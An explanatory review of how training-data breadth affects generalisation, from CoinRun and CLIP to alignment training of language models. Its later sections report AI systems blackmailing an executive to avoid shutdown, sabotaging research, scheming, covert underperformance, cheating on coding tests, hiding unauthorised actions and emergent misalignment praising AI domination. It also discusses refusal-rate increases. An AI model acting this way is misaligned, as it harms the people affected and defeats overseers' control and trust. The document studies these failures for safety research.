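Wider training data usually makes models more competent in unfamiliar conditions, but the benefit depends on what varies in the data, and training in one environment can make a model worse in others. Whether a model keeps the intended objective is a separate question, which most tests of competence can't answer because they use tasks where the goal is clear, such as naming the object in a picture.

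### How many levels an agent needs

In 2018, researchers commonly trained and tested game-playing agents on the same levels, so an agent could score well by memorising them. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, the OpenAI researchers who built the game CoinRun measured how much this mattered by training agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply, for 256 million steps each. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by agents with two kinds of network.

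| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, agents with the small network and agents with the deeper one both solved nearly every training level but failed a third of the new ones. The gap between success rates on training and new levels fell below two percentage points at 4,000 training levels for the deeper network and at 16,000 for the small one. In a game of random mazes, the gap was still 12 points with 16,000 training mazes and did not fall below one point until there were 64,000.

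Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the test to 16 games and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. They also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order. In most games the agents learned to get through the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

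### What made CLIP robust

Image classifiers had a similar weakness. Networks trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled photographs, typically lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on a new set of photographs collected in nearly the same way. Years of work on training methods had done little to reduce such losses. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images with their captions, lost only about 6 points.

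Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause. Networks that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other images, so they used a measure called *effective robustness*, which allows for this:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ gives the expected accuracy on new images for an ordinary network with the same ImageNet score. If ordinary networks that score 75% on ImageNet score 63% on the new images, a model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on the new images has an effective robustness of 6 points.

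To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. Models trained on these captions were no more robust than models trained on ordinary labels for the same photographs. The researchers then used about 15 million images from the photo site Flickr, on which CLIP's method does produce robust models. They trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% whose text named exactly one ImageNet category. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for CLIP's method, and was about as robust. The wording of prompts and the type of training loss made little difference. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images, because randomly shrinking a training set lowers accuracy but not effective robustness. The remaining explanation for CLIP's robustness was the choice of images.

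Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to the greater diversity of its training images. Their experiments show that the choice of images matters, but Flickr's photographs differ from ImageNet's in other ways too. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (*Quality Not Quantity*, 2022) tested diversity more directly by training CLIP models on six sources, separately and in combination. No source was best on every test. Models trained on images from the stock-photo site Shutterstock were the most robust on sketches, and models trained on images from Reddit were the most robust on objects seen from odd angles and against odd backgrounds.

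Models trained on a mixture of 7.5 million images from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION, a collection from across the web, had an effective robustness between those of models trained on 15 million images from either source alone. Using all 30 million images gave the same pattern. On any particular test, the mixture was less robust than the stronger source alone, so adding sources does not reliably make a model more robust than its best source would. A mixture may still be sensible when designers don't know which conditions a model will meet, since the best source for sketches may be a poor one for something else. Changing the data did at least help CLIP, whereas the specialised training methods in the DomainBed comparison barely improved on ordinary training.

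### From memorising tasks to solving new ones

Language models can learn a task from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, which is called *in-context learning*. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied how many tasks a model must be trained on before it can do this with new ones. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. A prompt contained up to 16 pairs, each with a list of eight random numbers, $x$, and a result, $y$, equal to $w\cdot x$ plus noise. The model had to predict each $y$ from its $x$ and the earlier pairs. All the training prompts came from a fixed pool of $M$ tasks.

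A model could solve this by memorising the pool and averaging its tasks according to how well each fits the prompt:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

It could also ignore the pool and estimate the weights from the prompt, using a standard method called ridge regression:

$$\hat w_{\text{gen}}=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

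Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, 0.25, and $X$ and $y$ contain the inputs and outputs of the prompt's examples. Suppose each task has a single weight, and the pool contains only the weights 1 and 3. A prompt gives the pairs (1, 5) and (2, 10), which come from a new task with a weight of 5. A memorising model estimates the weight as 3, the nearest in the pool, and predicts 9 for $x=3$. Ridge regression estimates the weight as 25/5.25, or about 4.76, and predicts 14.3, close to the correct answer of 15.

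Memorising the training tasks gives the lowest possible training loss, and models trained on up to about 64 tasks did memorise them. With larger pools of tasks, models moved toward ridge regression. Just below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more prompts from the same tasks made models memorise more and do worse on new tasks. Above it, the extra prompts made them better at new tasks, even though memorising would still have given a lower training loss.

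Giving a small model more layers raised its threshold, presumably because it could memorise more. Penalising large weights in the model lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. Doubling the number of weights in a task roughly doubled the number of tasks needed, which is encouraging because the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift in other settings, including one based on drawing balls from urns. It is less clear whether the shift is permanent. Marty and colleagues' compression account implies that enough data should eventually favour memorising again, because memorising predicts the training tasks slightly better. Raventós and colleagues trained small models four times as long and found no sign of a return to memorising above the threshold. *Distinct mechanisms underlying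 in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesises that above a critical diversity, a model never goes back to memorising.

### Spreading the training out

These experiments drew their pool from the whole range of possible tasks, whereas Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, restricted the range. Each task was a direction in ten-dimensional space, and every training prompt used a new direction within some angle of a fixed one. When that angle was below about 120°, models did well only on tasks within it, even though the supply of training tasks was unlimited. Above 120°, they did about equally well in every direction, including those nearly opposite the fixed one.

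This is a smaller extrapolation than it sounds, because in ten dimensions most directions are close to a right angle from any given one, so a region extending 120° from its centre already contains about 94% of them. Still, a model that had fitted its training tasks ideally would have failed on the remaining 6%, because it would have answered with the nearest task inside the region.

The theorem in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, that an even spread over a known domain is the safest choice, compares worst cases. Let $\mathcal F_{p,\varepsilon}$ be all the classifiers with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ (below one half) on training distribution $p$, and let $u$ be the uniform distribution over the domain. A test distribution $q$ counts as sufficiently diverse if its entropy $H(q)$, a measure of how spread out it is, is within $\gamma$ of the maximum. Then for every $p$,

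$$\max_{f\in\mathcal F_{u,\varepsilon}}\ \max_{H(q)\ge H(u)-\gamma}\text{err}_q(f)\ \le\ \max_{f\in\mathcal F_{p,\varepsilon}}\ \max_{H(q)\ge H(u)-\gamma}\text{err}_q(f)$$

For example, suppose 99% of training examples come from one half of the domain and 1% from the other. A classifier with a training error of 1% could be wrong about everything in the second half. If the examples were spread evenly over the whole domain, a classifier with the same training error would be wrong on only 1% of the domain, so its error on a test spread evenly over either half would be at most 2%.

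The guarantee weakens quickly as tests become narrower. It rules out total failure only if the error under uniform training is below $e^{-\gamma}$, which is 0.1% if a test can be confined to a thousandth of the domain. The theorem also doesn't account for inductive bias, and it assumes that training reaches the same error on any distribution, although a uniform one may be harder to learn.

### Agents trained in one environment

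Developers use reinforcement learning to improve language-model agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as online shopping. Simulated training environments are expensive to build, so agents usually train in far fewer settings than they will encounter in use.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models in one of five environments and tested them in all five. The environments are a simulated shopping site (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items in a text version of Minecraft (TextCraft), household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). The table gives average scores out of 100 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

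| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training in one environment raised the score there by an average of 41 points and the scores in other environments by an average of 3.4. Five of the 20 scores in other environments fell. Training in SearchQA helped in WebShop because the agent learned to write better search queries. Training in BabyAI cut the WebShop score by almost two thirds. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the lists of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. The agent came to depend on them, and then chose invalid actions in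 environments that did not provide them.

Negative transfer was much more common in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which used a model with 8 billion parameters and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. Training in one environment lowered success in another in 16 of 18 comparisons. The models had already been trained somewhat in WebShop or several of the environments, so they had recently acquired more skills that they could lose. This may partly explain the difference between the studies.

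They then looked for properties of an environment that predict how well a model keeps its other skills. The table shows the two that fitted best, along with the percentage-point changes in success rates for one of their starting models. Failed attempts count as 50 steps, the maximum.

| Trained in | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt | Change in same environment | Average change in other three |
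|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Agents lost less performance in other environments when their training environment gave them more to read and required longer plans. Realism did not seem to matter, since training in the abstract Sokoban caused smaller losses than training on the household tasks of ALFWorld. But with only four environments, many other properties would fit the results equally well. One is how much the agent learned, since ALFWorld produced both the largest gain and the largest losses. When the researchers doubled the training in Sokoban, the gain there rose to 68.4 points and the average loss elsewhere rose to 4.7, still less than ALFWorld's. The amount of learning therefore seems to affect the losses but not to explain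 them fully.

Liu, Guan and colleagues tested the effect of longer observations by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark that a wall was blue, to half the training runs. Success in other environments rose in 11 of 15 comparisons and fell in three. For example, the success rate in ALFWorld of an agent trained on WebShop rose from 17.0% to 25.8%. The added text may have helped because it taught agents to ignore unhelpful details, as irrelevant variation does elsewhere, and not because richer information is useful in itself.

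Reasoning step by step also helped preserve skills. An agent trained in ALFWorld succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks when it reasoned before acting, and in 1.0% when it had trained and acted without reasoning. Some agents first had supervised training on example runs, which the researchers compare to midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning. This supervised stage protected skills in the environments it covered. It did not cover Sokoban, where later training in WebShop lowered success from 14.1% to 9.0%. Without the supervised stage, success in Sokoban stayed at about 12.5%.

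### Several environments, in sequence or together

Training an agent in a second environment usually did little harm to its performance in the first. Across the 20 ordered pairs that Xi and colleagues tested, the score in the first environment fell by an average of 2 points. The largest fall was in TextCraft, from 80.9 to 71.6 after training in SearchQA. Earlier training could also interfere with later learning. An agent trained in ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored 75.6 in BabyAI, compared with 88.8 for one trained there alone.

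When training in one environment lowered scores in another, training in a second environment did not always restore them. After BabyAI, training in SearchQA brought the WebShop score back from 10.3 to 33.7, but training in ALFWorld brought it only to 13.6. The order of training also affected scores in TextCraft, which neither stage covered. Agents trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 there, compared with 25.0 for agents trained in the reverse order. Training in all five environments led to roughly similar final scores whether the environments were used one after another or mixed together, though there was some forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA when the stages were separate.

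Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue that developers should vary the rules of interaction: which actions are available, how the world responds, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. They argue that adding more tasks under one set of rules mainly improves competence under those rules. This is a position paper with no experiment, but the BabyAI result fits its argument, because thousands more BabyAI tasks would still have come with a list of available actions.

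### What breadth costs

Breadth can reduce performance on familiar tasks, especially in small models. In the original CoinRun experiments, increasing the number of training levels from 100 to 16,000 lowered the small network's success on those levels by about 10 points, while the deeper network's fell by little more than one. Goddard and colleagues found that models trained on a narrow range of tasks needed fewer examples than a general-purpose method to make good predictions within that range. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) finds that training on more diverse tasks helped two kinds of learner with new tasks. One became less accurate on its training tasks, while the main effect on the other was better generalisation.

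Wider training data also requires more computing. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) notes that agents usually need more interaction with the environment when they train on more levels. A single training run in one of Cobbe and colleagues' games took about 24 hours on a graphics processor. They considered it impractical to repeat their full comparison regularly, and recommended a standard test with 500 training levels, far fewer than the 10,000 that some games needed.

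### Competence and the wrong objective

Broader competence can make a model more harmful if it has learned the wrong objective. A model that breaks down in unfamiliar conditions can't get far with any goal, whereas the CoinRun agents were skilled enough to run past the moved coin. If Shah and colleagues' imagined social assistant had trained on a handful of restaurant websites, it might fail to make a booking when the sites changed during a pandemic, and its user would stay at home, but an assistant trained on thousands of websites would make the booking.

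An incompetent assistant can also be dangerous, and a more capable one would be better able to work out that restaurants had become unsafe. But knowing this would not change its bookings unless its objective gave it a reason to, and training on a thousand more websites would not provide that reason.

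## Does varied alignment training change how language models behave in unfamiliar situations?

Broader competence does not correct a wrong objective, so developers also train models directly on how to behave. This *alignment training* uses examples or rewards to make a model honest, careful and unwilling to help with harm. It can't cover every situation a widely used model will encounter. In 2026, researchers at OpenAI and at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published experiments on how far such training generalises to situations it left out. It sometimes generalised far, but most of the benefit seems to have come from the quality of the responses and rewards, because adding new situations to the training helped little when the responses or rewards were ordinary.

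### Why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several developers in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, a model handling a company's email reads that the company is about to shut it down and that the person in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, blackmailed that person. Tests like this are *honeypot evaluations*, which give a model an opportunity and a motive to misbehave.

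Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why*. The models remained competent. In one run, a model reasoned that its knowledge of an affair was its most effective leverage for protecting the goal in its instructions, and noted that using it could count as blackmail. The dilemma distinguishes a model that pursues its assigned goal by any means from one that does not.

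The researchers considered three explanations. The rewards in alignment training might have accidentally encouraged such behaviour, training for other skills might have generalised badly, or alignment training might not have covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. They think the third explanation was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of chats without tools, whereas in the tests the model acted on its own and used tools. The goals "behave well" and "behave well in chats" fitted that training equally well, much as "get the coin" and "reach the wall" both fitted the original CoinRun levels.

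Some of their results support this account. In a test that offered a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude, although the rate was still quite high when it was called Claude. Alignment training had apparently tied good behaviour partly to the name. The researchers also trained one of Anthropic's smaller models with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Its behaviour improved even without any of their new data, so the rewards probably weren't causing the problem. That run left out training for other skills, so it is weaker evidence that such training wasn't a cause.

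### Training on copies of the test

The obvious remedy was to train on scenarios like the tests. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of them, each with a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it. They kept about 10,000 responses in which the model declined to misbehave, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on those. Sonnet 4 finished pretraining before Anthropic published the original dilemmas, so it could not have read about them. The table shows its average misbehaviour rate across three honeypot evaluations involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Sizes are in tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes.

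| Added training data | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, ordinary good responses | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, responses with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on ordinary good responses helped surprisingly little, even though each one showed the model resisting a temptation very similar to those in the tests. To get better responses, the researchers gave the model extra instructions as it wrote them, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, then removed the instructions before training. In the new responses, the model made the same decisions but put more effort into the reasons. In one, it considers altering performance data but decides against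 it because that would be falsifying records. The researchers found similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 examples in each dataset, so the amount of data doesn't explain the improvement.

The advice data was much less like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests allowing immediate automated action only where the effects are small and easy to reverse. Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well on the honeypots as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled them.

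The model trained on advice also did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which looks for a wider range of misbehaviour than the honeypots do. Training on scenarios like the honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on the parts of the audit that the training had left out. Such training is risky because it can improve a test score without fixing the problem the test was meant to reveal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the blackmail test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the later Claude 4.6 models. Those models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in other ways too, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

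### Was it the variety or the answers?

Other comparisons make it doubtful that the advice data succeeded simply because its situations were unlike the tests. Claude wrote the data in several steps. It drafted a user's question and improved it, then drafted a response and rewrote that response to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave and why. Misbehaviour rose to only 2%, which is within the margin of error, when Kutasov and colleagues skipped improving the questions, but it rose to 19% when they skipped rewriting the responses.

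That is only about three percentage points better than the 22% with no added training. Without the last round of rewriting, the model improved little, even though it still saw users with a wide range of dilemmas and responses from a model instructed to follow the constitution. The same pattern appeared with scenarios that resembled the tests, where better responses to similar scenarios cut misbehaviour from 15% to 3%.

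It is harder to tell how much the change of situation added beyond the effect of good responses. The advice data matched the other data with far fewer tokens and did better on the audit, so the change may have mattered a lot. But the responses in the two datasets came from different procedures, and the advice responses may just have been better. Separating the effect of the situations from that of response quality would require putting both sets of situations through the same rewriting procedure and training on equal amounts of each.

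Reasons could help by narrowing down which rule the model learns. A response that declines to blackmail someone fits "don't deceive or coerce people", but it also fits "ignore embarrassing emails" and "do nothing when threatened with shutdown". If the response explains that coercion would be wrong even for a good goal, the two narrower rules don't account for the explanation. A model could learn to write such explanations without acting on them, but the honeypots measured what the model did, and its behaviour in them improved. The explanations were part of the visible response because the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning in all of these datasets.

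### Teaching a character through documents

Kutasov and colleagues also tried changing how a model expects AI systems to behave, before training it to chat. They took a base model, which has only been pretrained, and gave it a form of midtraining on documents that Claude had written in the style of ordinary web text. Some documents discussed the constitution, in formats such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Others were fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on general chats so that it could hold a conversation.

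Training on a large, well-constructed set of documents that emphasised stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 65% isn't comparable with the 22% for Sonnet 4, because it covers only blackmail and comes from a model with much less training. None of the stories was written to resemble the tests, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations with users. They narrated the character's reasons and emotions as well as its actions. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced the rates of blackmail and other honeypot misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers chose stories that modelled good mental health, such as setting boundaries and staying calm under criticism, but they say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

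Before writing any documents, Claude listed about a hundred types and divided them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast with a sceptical view of AI progress. Documents in the style of pretraining data worked best. The researchers believe that their variety of formats was important, but they did not test variety separately from the amount of text. Blackmail kept falling as the collection grew to about 350 million tokens, but the smaller collections were not random samples of the larger ones.

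In these experiments, the models that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less and gave better answers to open-ended questions about their values, which suggests they had not just learned to recite it. But they had not fully adopted the character. Their answers differed depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, and the same gap appeared in Opus 4.5. This is a mild version of the problem with names in the cancer research test.

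Later training might also undo the effect. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of one of Anthropic's smaller models, three of them trained on constitutional documents, and put all four through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The advantage from the documents and the better fine-tuning data persisted. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects of a different set of documents tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason, and did not carry over to more realistic chats and agent tasks.

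### Tools with nothing to do

One experiment changed the situations but not the users' requests. Anthropic's reinforcement learning for harmlessness mostly used chats in which a user makes a harmful request or tries to trick the model into complying. These chats covered many topics, but they had a short system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message) or none. Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions to some of them, and made the system prompts longer and more varied. Training on a mixture that included the altered chats reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots faster than training on the originals alone, even though the tools were never useful for the request and every conversation had a human user.

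The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* calls this reduction substantial, while the results section calls it small but significant. The results section's description is probably safer to rely on because it accompanies the data. Even a small effect would be interesting, because unused tools look like irrelevant variation, which could not teach the CoinRun agents to seek the coin.

The difference may be that "has no tools" was part of a proxy, like "by day" in the rule "get the coin by day and go right at night". Harmful requests correspond to the moved coin, because they are where good and bad behaviour differ. Adding tools to chats with harmful requests is evidence against "refuse harmful requests when there are no tools", whereas adding tools to harmless tasks would not be. Designers can get this benefit without making every training situation realistic, but they have to guess which feature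 is part of the proxy.

The gain could have come from either the tools or the system prompts, because the researchers changed both together. Some of the new prompts described circumstances in which helping with the harmful request would supposedly be acceptable, which gave the model more reason to comply as well as changing the format.

### Rewarding traits instead of actions

OpenAI's experiments all used reinforcement learning, without first training on special documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about possible harm. A language model wrote conversations that tested each trait in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a director has 50 minutes before a tour and wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse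 robots, which would require new firmware. The model being trained earns reward for discouraging an update to the whole fleet, limiting any update to a few robots that are charging, and being frank about the remaining risk.

These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data made up the other 95%. The researchers compared the result with a model that had the same starting point and the same amount of computing, but only standard data. On new conversations about seven of the traits, the average score rose from 40.6 to 60.7 out of 100. The model trained on the conversations also did better on 44 of 53 other tests of honesty, safety, cheating and quality of health advice, with an average gain of 9.1 points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were declines on three tests that the paper does not name.

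After the training, the model's scores rose by 4.7 points on a set of graduate-level science questions and by 7.1 on a test of software engineering, so it had not become less capable. Its better behaviour was also harder to undo with a prompt. When a prompt told the models to give bad medical advice, the average score on five health tests fell by 12 points for the trained model and by 25 for the comparison model. A prompt that encouraged careful advice helped both about equally.

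Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. A model that had been through the trait training then lost 8 points on a general test of misalignment, while one without it lost 36. But the second model had had no reinforcement learning, so the standard data might have provided some or all of the protection.

### The same conversations with a different reward

To separate the effect of the conversations from that of the rewards, the researchers trained another model on the same varied conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model with the trait rewards improved significantly on seven.

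This agrees with what happened when Kutasov and colleagues did not rewrite the responses. In both cases, training on a broad range of difficult situations had almost no effect until the data also showed how to behave well in them. Varying the situations while rewarding general helpfulness is like moving the coin and still rewarding the agent for reaching the wall. For example, when a user demands a definite diagnosis, pleasing the user conflicts with being honest about uncertainty, and a reward for following instructions may favour pleasing the user over being honest.

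### Training on health alone

In another run, the 5% contained only conversations about health, and the researchers tested the model on other subjects. It did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. The average gain was 11.3 points. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6 to 40.0, and its score for not deceiving people in its written reasoning rose from 59.5 to 66.3. A rise from 84.0 to 87.7 on a general test of misalignment could have been due to chance. Another model, whose trait data left out health and science, still improved on health and mental health tests, some of which used criteria written by doctors.

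So good behaviour carried over between subjects that have little in common on the surface. This counts against the view that alignment training needs to cover many domains. An impossible coding task and a conversation about an unproven treatment can both lead a model to claim something it can't support, and that similarity may matter more than the subject. Pretraining probably helps too, because the training text discusses honesty in many settings. A language model may therefore already connect honest medical advice with honest coding, much as RoBERTa came to use linguistic features after enough pretraining.

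The researchers do not report a direct comparison between training on one domain and training on twelve, so these runs don't show that one is as good as twelve. The model trained on health also continued to receive the standard data, which covers many other subjects, but it received no trait rewards in those subjects.

### How different were the tests?

The 53 tests came from many developers and used different formats and grading methods, but they may still have had a good deal in common with the training. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that tests of deception and cheating could depend on the same tendency toward honesty that their data rewarded. They see this as part of their hypothesis that good behaviour depends on a fairly small number of general traits. If it does, success on 44 tests is much weaker evidence than 44 independent successes would be.

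One study looked for general traits by comparing the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 tests. If a few traits explained most of the scores, a model that did well on one test should tend to do well on the others. The average correlation between tests was only 0.107, which is weak but higher than chance would produce. A single common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, against 15% to 21% for randomly shuffled scores. Some tests clearly measure related things, but the relationship is weak enough that a model could be honest in one kind of situation and not in another.

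Refusals also account for some of the gains. Across the alignment tests, the trained model refused 23.9% of requests and the comparison model 13.2%. In everyday chats, the rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. The researchers therefore also compared the models on 20 tests, counting only the questions that neither model refused. The trained model did better on 19 of them, with an average gain of 11 points. But seven of the 20 tests measured traits that training had rewarded. The average gain was 20 points on those seven and 6 on the other 13.

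The gain disappeared on two of the tests most relevant to hidden objectives. For avoiding deception in written reasoning, the comparison model scored 61.3 and the trained model 61.0. On a test of scheming, they scored 54.9 and 55.1 respectively. Refusing to take part can be the right response in such tests, so the extra refusals aren't necessarily a fault, but they don't show that the model would carry out a similar task honestly if it agreed to.

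The evidence on cheating at impossible coding tasks is also mixed. With refusals excluded, the trained model's score rose from 14.5 to 36.4. A separate analysis of whether a monitor could catch cheating found that both models misbehaved at similar rates (49.7% and 47.3%). The two analyses measure cheating differently, and it isn't clear which better reflects how the model would behave in real programming work.

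Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real conversations with OpenAI's models. The trained model did better on 14 of these, which makes it unlikely that it had only learned to behave well in artificial tests. But its average gain across the 16 was 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 on the other 37. The more realistic tests may have left less room for improvement, or the training may have helped less in ordinary use than the headline result suggests.

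### Training against scheming directly

OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, on training to reduce *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained models to reason through written principles against covert action before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming, in 26 tests that differed from the training situations. The rate for OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

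The reduction was very large in situations outside the training data, and it again came from training that included reasons as well as actions. The researchers still found misbehaviour when they searched further, and they could not rule out that the model behaved better partly because it often recognised the tests. They also did not study a model that was already scheming, which might use the training to hide its scheming better.

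Jagadeesh and colleagues later reused two of these tests, although their trait data did not cover deception with tools. After the training, misbehaviour fell from 68.0% to 39.4% on the scheming test and from 91.3% to 67.8% on the test of deceptive tool use. Training on general traits reduced misbehaviour on both tests but did not eliminate it. The models and scoring differ from those in the 2025 study, so the sizes of the reductions aren't comparable.

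### A less hopeful assessment

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, which describes the plans of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, Lindsey (2026) concludes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey says that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team now gives more attention to work that could help with current models, partly because Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions.

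This is a general judgement, not a controlled experiment, but it deserves considerable weight because it comes from the same company as *Teaching Claude Why*, seven months later, and covers more capable models. Anthropic has used the methods from that work on every model it has released since Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the company's blackmail tests and others like them. Models that very rarely misbehaved on honeypots evidently still misbehaved in real use. The incidents don't show how often this happens, though, or how much worse the models would have been without the training.

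Lindsey's view is also partly consistent with the experimental results. Kutasov and colleagues found that models generalised poorly when trained on scenarios like the tests, and when trained on varied situations with weaker responses. They succeeded after trying many versions of the data, but they do not fully understand why some versions worked, and they expect to need other methods for problems such as cheating to earn reward. An average developer's alignment training may well generalise poorly even if training on the best datasets generalises well.

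Test scores are still somewhat informative about real use. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the models that did better on one test of whether agents respect warnings also tended to do better in deployment. But the honeypots and most of the 53 benchmarks are short, staged episodes, probably near the edge of the training distribution (the shore of the island in *Broadening the training set for alignment*). An agent that works for days on real systems, meets unplanned obstacles and deals with other agents is much further from that distribution.

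## When does narrow training produce a broad change in a model's values?

When OpenAI rewarded good behaviour only in conversations about health, its model also cheated less at coding. Bad behaviour can spread in the same way, so narrow data can teach broad objectives. How far a behaviour spreads depends heavily on the concepts the model formed in pretraining, so its effective training distribution is the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data combined.

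### Insecure code and bad advice

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Each response contained only code with a security flaw, with no warning to the user. On new programming requests, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also answered some unrelated questions by asserting that AIs should enslave humans, giving illegal advice or praising Nazi ideology. On eight selected questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

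The rate varies widely. It was only 6% on 48 questions the team had chosen in advance, as Nadaf points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). It rose to about 50% with the later GPT-4.1 and was close to zero in weaker models.

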